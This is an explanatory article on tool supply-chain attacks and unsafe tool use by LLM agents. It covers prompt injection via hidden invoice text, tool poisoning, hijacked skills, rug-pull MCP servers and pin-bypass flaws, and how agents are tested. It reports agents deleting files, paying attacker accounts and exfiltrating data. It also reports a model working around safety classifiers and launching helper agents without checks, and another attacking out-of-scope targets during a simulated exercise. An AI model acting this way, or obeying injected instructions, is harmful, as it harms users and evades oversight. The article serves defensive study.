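# Tool supply-chain attacks and unsafe tool use by LLM agents

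## How agents use tools, and how a tool call can do harm

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It acts by calling tools, which are programs or online services that read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a folder of files or a bank account. A model without tools can only suggest steps for its user to carry out, which makes the user its "hands", as Granados puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). When an agent uses tools to carry out the steps itself, the user no longer looks at each one first.

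Harm can come from the tool itself or from how the agent uses it. In a tool supply-chain attack, a third party supplies a malicious or compromised tool or dependency. In unsafe tool use, the tool works as it should, but the agent makes a harmful or unintended call, such as sending money to the wrong account or a confidential file to the wrong person. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, and the answer affects which defences help.

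### One tool call, step by step

In an invented example, a small furniture maker runs an agent that pays the invoices its suppliers send by email. The agent has a mail tool that reads the inbox and sends messages, a file tool that opens and edits documents in the accounts folder, and a payment tool that transfers money from the company's bank account.

Before the agent opens any email, the software around the model loads a description of each tool into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Each description contains the tool's name, an explanation in ordinary language of what it does, and a list of the arguments it accepts. For the payment tool, these might be a payee, an account number and an amount. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) explains that agents choose tools based on these descriptions. The model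 does not normally see the tools' code.

An employee now asks the agent to pay the day's invoices. The model writes text that names the mail tool and its arguments. The surrounding software reads that text, runs the tool with the company's password and adds the result, the new emails, to the context. The model finds an invoice from a timber supplier and calls the file tool to compare it with the purchase order. Then it calls the payment tool with the supplier's name, account number and the amount due. The software adds the bank's confirmation to the context, and the model either makes another call or reports that it has finished. *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the parts of this cycle "action input", "action execution", "observation" and "final answer".

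Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, write a single call as a function:

Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

Here T is the tool, θ the arguments, C the credentials and resources the call can use, o the output returned to the model, and Δ the side effects in the world. When the agent pays for timber, o is the bank's confirmation and Δ is the movement of money. The model chooses T and θ, but the company set C when it connected the bank account. The model learns about Δ only through o, so a malicious tool can return an ordinary confirmation while doing something else.

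### MCP servers and skills

The furniture maker doesn't have to write its own tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by separate servers. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*. In the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the host is the LLM application, servers provide tools and data, and clients are connectors inside the host that link it to the servers. A bank might run a server for the payment tool, and a software firm might run another for mail. The agent requests a list of tools from each server, so the text describing those tools in the model's context comes from whoever operates the server.

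The agent's call to the server is short. A sample from the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) contains little more than the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and one argument, the query "otters". That revision also removed sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client details. A server that has to remember something between calls issues a handle, which the agent returns as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol, 2026, change log). If the bank's server opens a draft transfer, the model must also copy the draft's number correctly into later calls.

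Servers can offer documents and prompt templates as well as tools. According to AlgeriaTech, the application decides when to fetch a document, while the model decides when to call a tool.

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for one kind of task. The furniture maker might install a skill that explains how to match an invoice against a purchase order and includes a script for reading totals out of PDF files. Anthropic published an open standard for skills in December 2025 and OpenAI soon adopted it, according to Box's *AI agents are creating new supply chain crisis*. The code in a skill can do serious damage. For a case study in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave the agent program OpenClaw a third-party skill that supposedly looked up the weather. Its code read sensitive local files, sent their contents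 to an outside address and deleted local resources.

### Indirect prompt injection

Everything an agent reads goes into the same context as its instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in content the agent will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the agent fetches the text itself during its normal work, rather than the attacker sending it to the agent.

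Suppose an attacker, posing as the timber supplier, emails the furniture maker an invoice containing one line of white text on a white background. The line says that the supplier has changed banks and that all open invoices are payable to a new account. A clerk who opened the invoice would see nothing odd, but the mail tool returns the full text, including the hidden line. A payment instruction is hardly out of place among the inputs of a model that pays invoices. The model then calls the payment tool with the attacker's account number, even though both tools have worked as their makers intended.

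*Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a book-length survey, reports two explanations for why such attacks succeed: models fail to distinguish information from instructions to act on, and they judge poorly whether an instruction is safe. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which attackers hid instructions in images and sounds through changes that people cannot perceive, so a scanned invoice might carry an attack as well as a typed one.

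An injected instruction can also spread. If the white line told the agent to forward the invoice to every supplier in its address book, any supplier with a similar agent would receive the same instruction. Jiang and colleagues call this a "Viral Agent Loop" and point to Morris II, a demonstration in which researchers got an email agent to leak its context and pass on the hostile text. The attack needed only a model that complied and a mail tool that could send without restriction, so it did not depend on a flaw in the code.

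OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2026 ranking for LLM applications. The ranking drew on research into thousands of real-world AI security incidents (OWASP, 2026). However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded cases of prompt injection itself remain limited, so the top rank depends a good deal on expert judgement. The count may also be too low, because a payment induced by an attacker can leave the same log entry as a legitimate one.

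### Liu et al.'s two classes of threat

Section 19.2 of the survey by Liu and colleagues covers what they call action safety threats, which are threats to the part of an agent that turns plans into tool calls. In the first version, from March 2025, they divide these threats into supply-chain attacks and risks in tool usage.

Liu and colleagues describe a supply-chain attack as one that compromises the external services an agent relies on, rather than the agent itself. The furniture maker would suffer one if it installed a free PDF reader designed to copy every invoice to a server abroad. Risks in tool usage remain even when every tool is secure. Liu and colleagues include unauthorized actions, data leakage and excessive permissions among these risks, and add that an agent may choose the wrong tool.

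They define an unauthorized action as one in which an adversary manipulates the agent into doing something unintended, such as paying the false timber account. This definition is narrower than it needs to be, because a tool call can do harm without an adversary. Deng and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to share confidential engineering notes with a colleague but forgets to give the address. The agent may make up an address from the colleague's name and share the notes with whoever owns it. The invoice agent could likewise guess a missing digit in an account number. OWASP's separate list of risks for agents allows for such cases. Its definition of tool misuse, as summarised in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, includes misuse caused by ambiguous prompts or excessive privileges as well as by poisoned inputs.

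Data leakage occurs when a tool call exposes private information, either in the agent's output or in what it sends to a third party's service. For example, a supplier asks why a payment is late, and the invoice agent replies with the whole payment ledger attached, including every other supplier's bank details. Neither tool is dangerous alone in this case, because the file tool only reads and the mail tool has access only to what the agent gives it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists such combinations as a separate risk. It also warns that secrets can escape through error messages and logs even when the agent's visible answer contains none.

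Excessive permissions do no harm until something else goes wrong, but they determine how bad the result can be. The invoice agent needs to read the accounts folder and pay known suppliers. If its credentials also let it delete the folder and pay anyone any sum, a single injected line can make it do both. Some excess permissions come from the environment the agent runs in rather than from its tools. An agent that runs on the bookkeeper's computer may inherit access to every account the bookkeeper has logged in to, a problem that *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* treats separately as "ambient authority". Excessive agency, OWASP's entry for agents with more power than their task needs, rose from sixth place to third in its 2026 ranking.

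### The dispute over the term "supply chain"

Liu and colleagues count a malicious web page as a supply-chain attack because the agent relies on the page as an external resource. But they also describe prompt injection as a cause of unauthorized actions, under risks in tool usage, so their categories overlap. The white line in the invoice fits both, because the first category describes where an attack came from and the second describes what it caused.

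There is a serious argument for using "supply chain" in the broad sense. Developers of ordinary software fix its dependencies before release, so they can list and verify them. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent assembles its dependencies while it runs, and that a document it retrieves can steer it as effectively as a code library can. They therefore apply the term to both, but distinguish the data supply chain, which covers what the agent reads and remembers, from the tool supply chain.

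Deng and colleagues define supply-chain threats more narrowly, as flaws in tools or the compromise of tools. They use "Agent2Tool" threat for anything that goes wrong in the exchange between agent and tool, such as a risky command or the exposure of a user's data in transit. But they do not keep to their definition of supply-chain threats, since their first example is a web page with hidden instructions.

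| Case | Liu and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF reader with malicious code | Supply-chain attack | Supply-chain threat | Tool supply chain |
| Hidden line in an emailed invoice | Supply-chain attack by origin, tool-usage risk by effect | Outside the definition of a supply-chain threat, but like its first example | Data supply chain |
| Sound payment tool with too much authority | Risk in tool usage | Agent2Tool threat | Tool supply chain, at the moment of the call |

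As the bottom row shows, Jiang and colleagues extend the term in their own way. Their tool supply chain covers finding a tool, loading its code and invoking it, so it includes the misuse of a tool that has nothing wrong with it.

Practitioners' lists mostly treat these risks separately. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has separate entries for agent goal hijacking, tool misuse and supply-chain vulnerabilities. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications also separates prompt injection, excessive agency and supply-chain risks.

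Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, object to classifying threats along a single dimension. An attack may enter through a tool's reply, stay in the agent's memory and cause an unauthorized action much later, and a single label hides that path. They instead label each threat by the component it affects, the boundary it crosses and the security property it violates. Their objection is fair when the categories are used to show how attacks unfold, but weaker when they are used to decide which safeguard to install at which point.

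### Why the distinction matters for defence

From here on, "tool supply-chain attack" means only an attack that reaches the agent through a tool or tool dependency that a third party supplies. Hostile text that arrives through a legitimate, uncompromised tool is indirect prompt injection, and the harmful call it causes is unsafe tool use.

The furniture maker can inspect a mail tool before installing it, but the inspection will not show whether next week's email contains hidden instructions. A model that ignored every hidden instruction would still not stop the malicious PDF reader from copying invoices, because the copying happens in the tool's own code, which the model cannot observe.

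The remedies in the surveys show how the broad label "supply-chain attacks" can mislead. Under that label, Liu and colleagues recommend using worked examples in the prompt and several rounds of dialogue to make models notice where information ends and instructions begin, marking text by its source, and rerunning the agent's steps with the user's request masked to see whether a suspicious call still appears. These all address hostile text. Of the remedies they list, only sandboxing would restrain malicious code. Deng and colleagues recommend stricter audits and using only trusted tools, but these measures would not have stopped the web page in their own example.

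Verified tools and fixed permissions are not enough to prevent injection attacks. Jiang and colleagues observe that a manipulated agent can do harm with a legitimate tool. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that static permission rules cannot distinguish a call the developer wanted from one that malicious content triggered. In the payment example, the tool has to be able to pay suppliers, and the attacker claims to be a supplier.

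The work also falls to different people. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) assigns resistance to prompt injection largely to model developers, while organisations that deploy agents can draw on established infrastructure controls. The furniture maker cannot retrain the model it rents, but it can decide which tools to install and what its bank credentials allow.

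In tool poisoning, a supplier hides instructions in a tool's description. Google's security guidance warns that deceptive descriptions of third-party tools can trick an agent into harmful actions. The attack works like prompt injection, since the model follows instructions in text it should treat only as information. But the text comes with the tool, so this is a supply-chain attack, and the company can read the description before the agent does.

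## Checking a tool before an agent may use it

Suppose the furniture maker's suppliers start sending scanned invoices, so its agent needs a new tool that can read totals from an image. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process from that need to a finished call into three phases. In discovery, the agent or its owner chooses a tool. In implementation, software fetches and loads the tool's code. In invocation, the agent runs the tool with particular arguments and credentials, and an attacker can cause harm at this phase even if the tool is sound. Checks on the tool itself therefore belong in discovery and implementation.

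### Attacks on discovery

Yang and colleagues write discovery as a function that turns an intent into the identifier of a tool:

f_resolve(Intent) → Tool_ID

An attacker adds misleading text, ε_adv, to the descriptions or search results that the agent consults, and the same intent then leads to the attacker's tool:

f_resolve(Intent + ε_adv) → Tool_ID_malicious

None of the attacker's code has run at this point. The agent has only picked the wrong tool.

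Attackers can exploit package names that models invent. A model that needs a package for reading scanned invoices may write a plausible name for one that doesn't exist. Normally the installation then fails. But research cited by Yang and colleagues found that the invented names are predictable and recur across prompts and models. An attacker can register a likely name in a public package index and wait for an agent to install it. The installation then succeeds, and the log shows no error.

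Real packages can be risky too. Tencent (2026), which uses the term "ghost dependencies" in its work on coding agents, warns that attackers can study which dependencies a model tends to add in a given situation, then poison one of those packages or exploit a known flaw in it. Tencent offers a plugin meant to counter this. Some risks require no preparation by an attacker. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install deprecated servers they recall from training data, with high-severity flaws that nobody is fixing.

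Attackers can also write a tool's description so that agents choose it over honest tools. Agents commonly choose a tool by comparing the meaning of the request with that of each description. If an honest tool's description reads "extracts text from images", a rival that mentions invoices, totals, suppliers and purchase orders may rank above it for the furniture maker's request. Yang and colleagues call this "semantic masquerading" and cite benchmarks in which small changes to descriptions made strong models noticeably worse at choosing tools. The practice is hard to police because honest developers also write descriptions to attract use.

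Tool poisoning puts instructions to the model in a tool's description. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) traces how this text reaches the model. MCP doesn't restrict the length or content of descriptions, and the frameworks examined in the paper, which are code libraries for building agents, copy them word for word into the model's context. Hostile text in the description takes effect while the model plans, and hostile text in an argument's explanatory notes takes effect when the model fills in that argument.

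The model reads the descriptions of all its tools together, so a poisoned description can change how the agent uses a legitimate tool. The new invoice reader's description could affect what the agent enters in the payment tool, even if the agent never calls the invoice reader. Some models follow such text much more often than others.

### Attacks on implementation

Once the agent or its owner has chosen a tool, software has to load it:

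Load(Tool_ID) → Runtime Code

An agent can choose the right tool, and the tool's description can be accurate, while its code also does something else. A backdoored invoice reader might return correct totals and copy files only when it finds a folder with a certain name. The agent's written reasoning would look normal throughout, and a short trial of the tool would probably miss the backdoor.

The fault may also lie in code that the tool's developer did not write. Most tools rely on other packages, which rely on further packages. Yang and colleagues point out that common package managers let a package run code while it installs. A compromised dependency can therefore act before the agent first calls the tool. An agent that sets up its own working environment treats such an installation as a routine step in its task.

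A third route is to take over a legitimate tool that already has users. *Plugin4Shell*, by AIR, a firm that sells security products for agents, cites the firm's earlier research on 925 skills in use that were vulnerable to this. According to AIR, takeovers of the underlying repositories hijacked those skills from their maintainers and affected 134,000 agents.

### How common malicious skills are

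A company looking for a tool can't assume that someone else has screened it. The security firm OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 publicly indexed MCP servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some listings pointed to expired domains, and anyone who registers one of those domains can respond to the agents that still connect to it.

There are several counts of malicious skills, nearly all from firms that sell security products. The antivirus company ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills and classed more than 3,000 as directly malicious, or about one in 300, and around 25,000 as suspicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* gives a higher rate, with 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from major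 marketplaces, or one for every 52 skills.

The share of skills flagged depends heavily on the criterion. Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills it sampled, seven times the rate of confirmed payloads. A skill can have a critical flaw because its author was careless, so the larger figure measures danger more than intent. ESET's suspicious group is likewise about eight times as large as its malicious group.

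VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, found hundreds of actively malicious skills for the agent program OpenClaw within a few days, according to its *From Automation to Infection* (2026). The skills posed as useful automation and delivered familiar malware, including programs that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control. By October the service had analysed 35,878 skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) uses that larger sample to examine skills written to get past reviewers.

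### Reading and scanning

The furniture maker can read a tool's description and code before installing it, or run a program that searches them for signs of an attack. Shaikh and Montaruli, who work for the software company Dynatrace, tested a simple scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in the text and implements the checks that security guidance recommends. It rejected 20 of their 45 poisoning scenarios. It also wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%).

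The scenarios suggest why a pattern scanner misses so much. Some encode the instruction in a form the model can decode, switch to another language or use characters that are invisible on screen. Others split the instruction into pieces that look harmless separately. Only 26 of the 45 put the hostile text in the tool's description. In some of the others, it arrives in a tool's reply, which doesn't exist when someone scans the tool before installation.

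False alarms matter because most tools are harmless. As a rough illustration, suppose three of 1,000 tools are malicious, which is close to ESET's rate for skills. A scanner with these error rates would flag about 72 harmless tools and one or two of the three malicious ones, so someone would have to read more than 70 reports to tell them apart.

Workloft, a small firm, had a similar experience with a more elaborate scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running it on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. It reported 276 high or critical findings. They read them all and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate, mostly about settings or habits the firm already knew of, and 269 were false. Some of the false findings concerned skills that quote a typical injection phrase to tell the agent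 to ignore it.

The same scanner blocked nine of ten malicious skills that Alfred and Bob had written as a test, so it is somewhat useful as a gate. But ten is a small sample, and the testers made no repeated attempts to evade this particular scanner, as a determined attacker could. They also left off its optional mode in which a language model reads the skill. Snyk's researchers doubt that such a mode is enough by itself, and argue in their *Technical Report* (2026) that simple prompts to a language model miss the nuances of skill instructions.

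### Approval at installation

Many agent programs ask the user or an administrator to approve a tool before its first use. The approval is based on how the tool looks at that moment, and three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how an attacker can wait until after approval to act.

The tool postmark-mcp was a counterfeit of an MCP server for the email service Postmark. It worked as expected and gained users. Then, in September 2025, an update made it send a hidden copy of each outgoing email to the attacker. BeyondMachines, a security news site, explains that the AI assistants had no way to notice the extra recipient and kept sending mail. The users had already given the server full access to their email, so it needed no further permission.

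The security firm Koi estimated that the attack affected about 300 organisations. It assumed that roughly a fifth of the package's 15,000 downloads were active installations, which gives 3,000 installations, or about ten per organisation. The figure of 300 is therefore a guess based on download statistics, and nobody has counted the victims.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), an August 2026 report by the security firm Pillar Security, describes an MCP server that can become malicious without a software update. The server offers two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it, and counts each client's tool calls. After three calls, it returns different tool descriptions, which direct the agent to look for passwords, access keys and similar secrets on the user's computer and to hide this from the user. MCP lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed, so a compatible agent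 can load the new descriptions without anyone reinstalling anything. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have made only two calls and seen nothing wrong.

The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposals to change someone else's code on the hosting site GitHub. One account sent 23 of them to unrelated projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Most would have added the server's address to a project's configuration. When Pillar reviewed the requests, maintainers had closed 19, four remained open and none had been merged through GitHub's merge function, so Deadbugz shows the attacker's method more clearly than any damage.

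AIR built the third case itself to show that the checks could fail. In June 2026 it published a harmless-looking skill that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR got it into popular marketplaces, advertised it and then replaced the content at the web address, which did not require changing the file the scanners had checked.

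AIR says it reached over 26,000 agents, but that is the firm's own figure, and it sells security products. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checks AIR's account against the pull request, the review and the skill file that remain on GitHub, and identifies which parts he could verify and which come only from AIR.

Criminals use the same tactic. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers August 2026 findings by Zenity Labs, part of another security vendor. Attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though that count may include automated and repeated downloads.

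Fogel recommends that agent programs record a fingerprint of each tool's description when the tool is approved, compare it with what the server sends later, and ask for approval again if the two differ. This check would expose Deadbugz after the third call. It would not have exposed postmark-mcp if the update changed only the code, or AIR's skill, whose fingerprint would also have stayed the same. To guard against AIR's method, the furniture maker would have to refuse skills that load instructions from elsewhere, or save a copy of the linked page and review that as well.

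### Pinning a reviewed version

Pinning means telling the software to install one exact version of a tool. Marketplaces for coding agents do this with a commit hash, a 40-character string that git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, computes from a snapshot of the code. If the code changes, so does the hash. Someone reviews the snapshot once, and every user should then receive the same code. If the users of postmark-mcp had pinned an earlier version, they would not have received the update that copied their mail.

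In September 2026 AIR showed that four leading coding agents did not enforce their pins, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026) explains how it works in *Plugin4Shell*. The agents requested the pinned hash from git but did not check that the code they received matched it. Git allows a branch (a named line of development) to have a name that looks exactly like a hash, and when a branch's name matches the pinned hash, git can pick the branch instead. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the pinned hash lead to different code. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the reviewed version. Google's Gemini CLI failed in a slightly different way, with the same result.

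The attack needed no action from the user beyond installing a plugin that someone had properly reviewed and pinned. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, but a plugin's author has that from the start, and AIR's work on hijacked skills suggests that outsiders can often get it.

The fix is for the agent to compute the commit of the code it fetched and stop if that differs from the pin. Anthropic added a fix to Claude Code, and OpenAI added one to Codex. By 21 September, Microsoft had released none for GitHub Copilot, and Google had decided against one because it is retiring the Gemini CLI. AIR argues that marketplaces can't close the gap themselves, since the agent resolves the pin. AIR sells its own marketplace and filter and advertises that their users were safe, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real.

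Pinning a tool to one release may still leave its dependencies free to change. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports on a test by Corelight, which sells network security products. Corelight had pinned an MCP server to one release on an administrator's computer. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the encryption library.

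The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads and starts the server. It used the pinned release of the server but ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. Each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever dependency versions were then on the public package index. A hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours before someone removes it, so frequent rebuilding raises the chance of installing one. Corelight also looked at 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and the recommended way of installing 23 of them had a similar weakness.

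Corelight then froze five servers completely. It installed each one once from a lock file with hashes, started it directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks it started the five servers 457 times, and the installed packages never changed. But when Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Freezing protects the furniture maker from bad updates but can leave it exposed to old bugs, so whoever freezes its invoice reader must also watch for newly discovered flaws and review each replacement.

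### Signatures

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. Software projects increasingly add signed provenance, a record of which source code and build system produced a package. If the furniture maker knows the key or repository of the developer it trusts, it can reject a package from anyone else. These checks work well against impostors. A user who had checked the origin of postmark-mcp could have seen that Postmark had not published it, and a package registered under an invented name has no trusted publisher.

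Signatures prove origin, though, and a legitimate source can still deliver malicious code. In May 2026 a self-spreading program poisoned roughly 170 packages in npm and PyPI, the main public indexes for JavaScript and Python. OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), an entry in a threat feed, reports that the poisoned npm packages had valid provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used scale for how well a project protects its build process. OffSeq explained in June that the attackers had subverted the systems that build the packages. Those systems then signed the malicious versions as usual, so the attackers didn't need to forge a signature.

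Yang and colleagues want agents to choose which tools to run by cryptographic provenance instead of by how well a tool's description matches the request. This would clearly improve discovery, because a persuasive description would no longer be enough to get a tool installed. But a valid signature on AIR's test skill would have correctly identified AIR as the signer, and one from an author who turns malicious after a year of honest releases would be just as accurate. With a remote server like the one in Deadbugz, the furniture maker may not have a file to verify. It can confirm which server it has reached, but the operator can change the code there at any time.

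## Testing how an agent behaves with its tools

Even if the furniture maker vets its tools carefully, its agent can still use a sound tool badly. Testers can measure how often this happens by giving the agent tasks and watching which calls it makes, preferably without access to the company's real accounts. Published tests report failure rates from zero to almost 100%, partly because testers count different things as failures.

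### Accidents with working tools

In 2026 a coding agent deleted 48,000 of a developer's files because it mishandled Windows junctions, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a folder entry that leads to a folder stored elsewhere, so a deletion that follows junctions can reach files far outside the intended folder. The reported cause involves no attacker and no faulty tool. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* names the agent as Anthropic's Claude Code, though it qualifies the story with "allegedly". The files were deleted at roughly 470 a second, too fast for anyone watching to do much.

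In July 2026 several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and whole databases without authorisation, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is better evidence that developers complained than of what went wrong in each case.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in September, gives measured rates from tests in realistic office applications, such as email and project management. The tasks involved ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran its models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval, for instance before a purchase.

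| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

For the furniture maker, the row on transactions matters most. The policy helped the older model a great deal and the newer one much less, and it did not reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration. An agent with no failures in 300 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, so the zeros warrant some caution. OpenAI itself warns that a test without failures does not establish reliability elsewhere.

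OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the 4.3% does not estimate how often ordinary payments would go wrong. Anthropic monitored everyday use of the model Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launching helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is usually one model output, and a long task takes many, so the rate per task would be higher.

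### Emulated sandboxes

Building realistic applications for testing an agent takes time. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of that work by using a language model to simulate the tools. The agent makes its calls as usual, but no tool runs. Instead, a second model, originally GPT-4, reads each call and writes a reply the tool might have given. The agent can't damage anything in this emulated sandbox because every file and payment is invented. Another model then reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent acted safely.

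ToolEmu has 144 test cases covering 311 tools and nine kinds of risk, including privacy breaches and financial loss. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a study that uses ToolEmu, explains that the user's instruction in these cases is harmless but incomplete, so the danger lies in what the agent assumes. An adversarial version of the emulator sets up situations where the agent is more likely to fail.

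To test the invoice agent, a tester might write the request "Pay what we owe the timber supplier" and give the emulator the descriptions of the mail, file and payment tools, with a note that the risk is paying the wrong amount. The agent calls the mail tool to search for the supplier's invoices, and the emulator invents two with the same number, one for €1,400 and one for €4,100. When the agent tries to open the purchase order, the emulator reports that the file is locked. If the agent then calls the payment tool for €4,100, the emulator returns an ordinary confirmation.

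The judge scores the run's safety from 0 to 3 (entirely safe), based on how likely and how severe the harm is. A separate score measures helpfulness, because an agent that refused every task would otherwise look perfect. In this example, the best run ends with the agent asking the bookkeeper a question.

Emulation is faster than using a real sandbox. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives a time of about 15 minutes for ToolEmu, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Testers can also use emulation to stage events that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to arrange, such as a bank outage halfway through a batch of payments.

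But the results are less accurate. Human reviewers confirmed that only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real-world risks, so if a test of the invoice agent flagged 16 failures, about five would probably be false alarms. The emulator might report a balance of €3,000 and then confirm a payment of €4,100, or the judge might mark down a payment that the purchase order justified. An emulator can also miss a danger. If the model simulates a file system in which deleting a folder affects only that folder, the accident with the junctions could not happen in the test.

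OpenAI now uses a more elaborate form of emulation. To test GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model generate a replacement. A language model simulated the tools' replies and could run code in a reconstructed workspace to help produce them. A monitoring system then checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%).

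To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI gave a model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Astra, the agent being tested, showed awareness of a test in its written reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the simulation understates the danger. When OpenAI excluded cases where either Astra or its predecessor showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

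The UK AI Security Institute used emulated tools to run a test that would be irresponsible on real targets. According to OpenAI, the institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included supply-chain attacks, such as making honest contributions to an open-source project to build trust and get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra sometimes spotted errors in the simulation, and the institute could not yet say how much that influenced Astra's actions.

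### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

Emulation also lets researchers present the same situation to a model in several ways. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in three ways, using 328 risky runs from ToolEmu. The models were first given abstract descriptions, such as an agent freeing up disk space by deleting files without checking their importance, and asked whether the action was risky. They answered yes more than 98% of the time. When given the full record of the run, with every call and reply, they identified the risk in 78.2% of cases on average. Tang and colleagues then cut each run off just before the risky action and had the model continue as the agent. The models acted safely in only 13.3% of cases on average.

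These numbers probably overstate the gap. Every description and record was risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on the questions. The 328 runs were also all cases where an agent had already gone wrong, and a model passed the last test only if the judge gave it the top safety score.

The proposed remedy relies on models being better at spotting a risky action than at avoiding it. Before the agent's tool call runs, a verifier built on the same model reviews it and can send it back with a criticism. Because models judge general descriptions more reliably, the situation is restated in general terms before the review. For the invoice agent, a page of emails and account numbers might become "the agent is about to pay one of two conflicting invoices without asking".

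Across eight models, the average pass rate rose from 14.0% to 69.3%, a gain of 55.3 percentage points. Tang and colleagues call this a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but the share of runs that failed fell from 86.0% to 30.7%, a cut of about 64%.

Safety guidelines in the agent's prompt achieved more than half of that gain without a verifier, raising the average pass rate to 45.3%. The verifier needs extra computation, but a single round of criticism gave most of the benefit on the one model where Tang and colleagues varied the number of rounds. With the verifier, helpfulness stayed close to its level with the guidelines, but it was low, and no model averaged above 1.5 out of 3.

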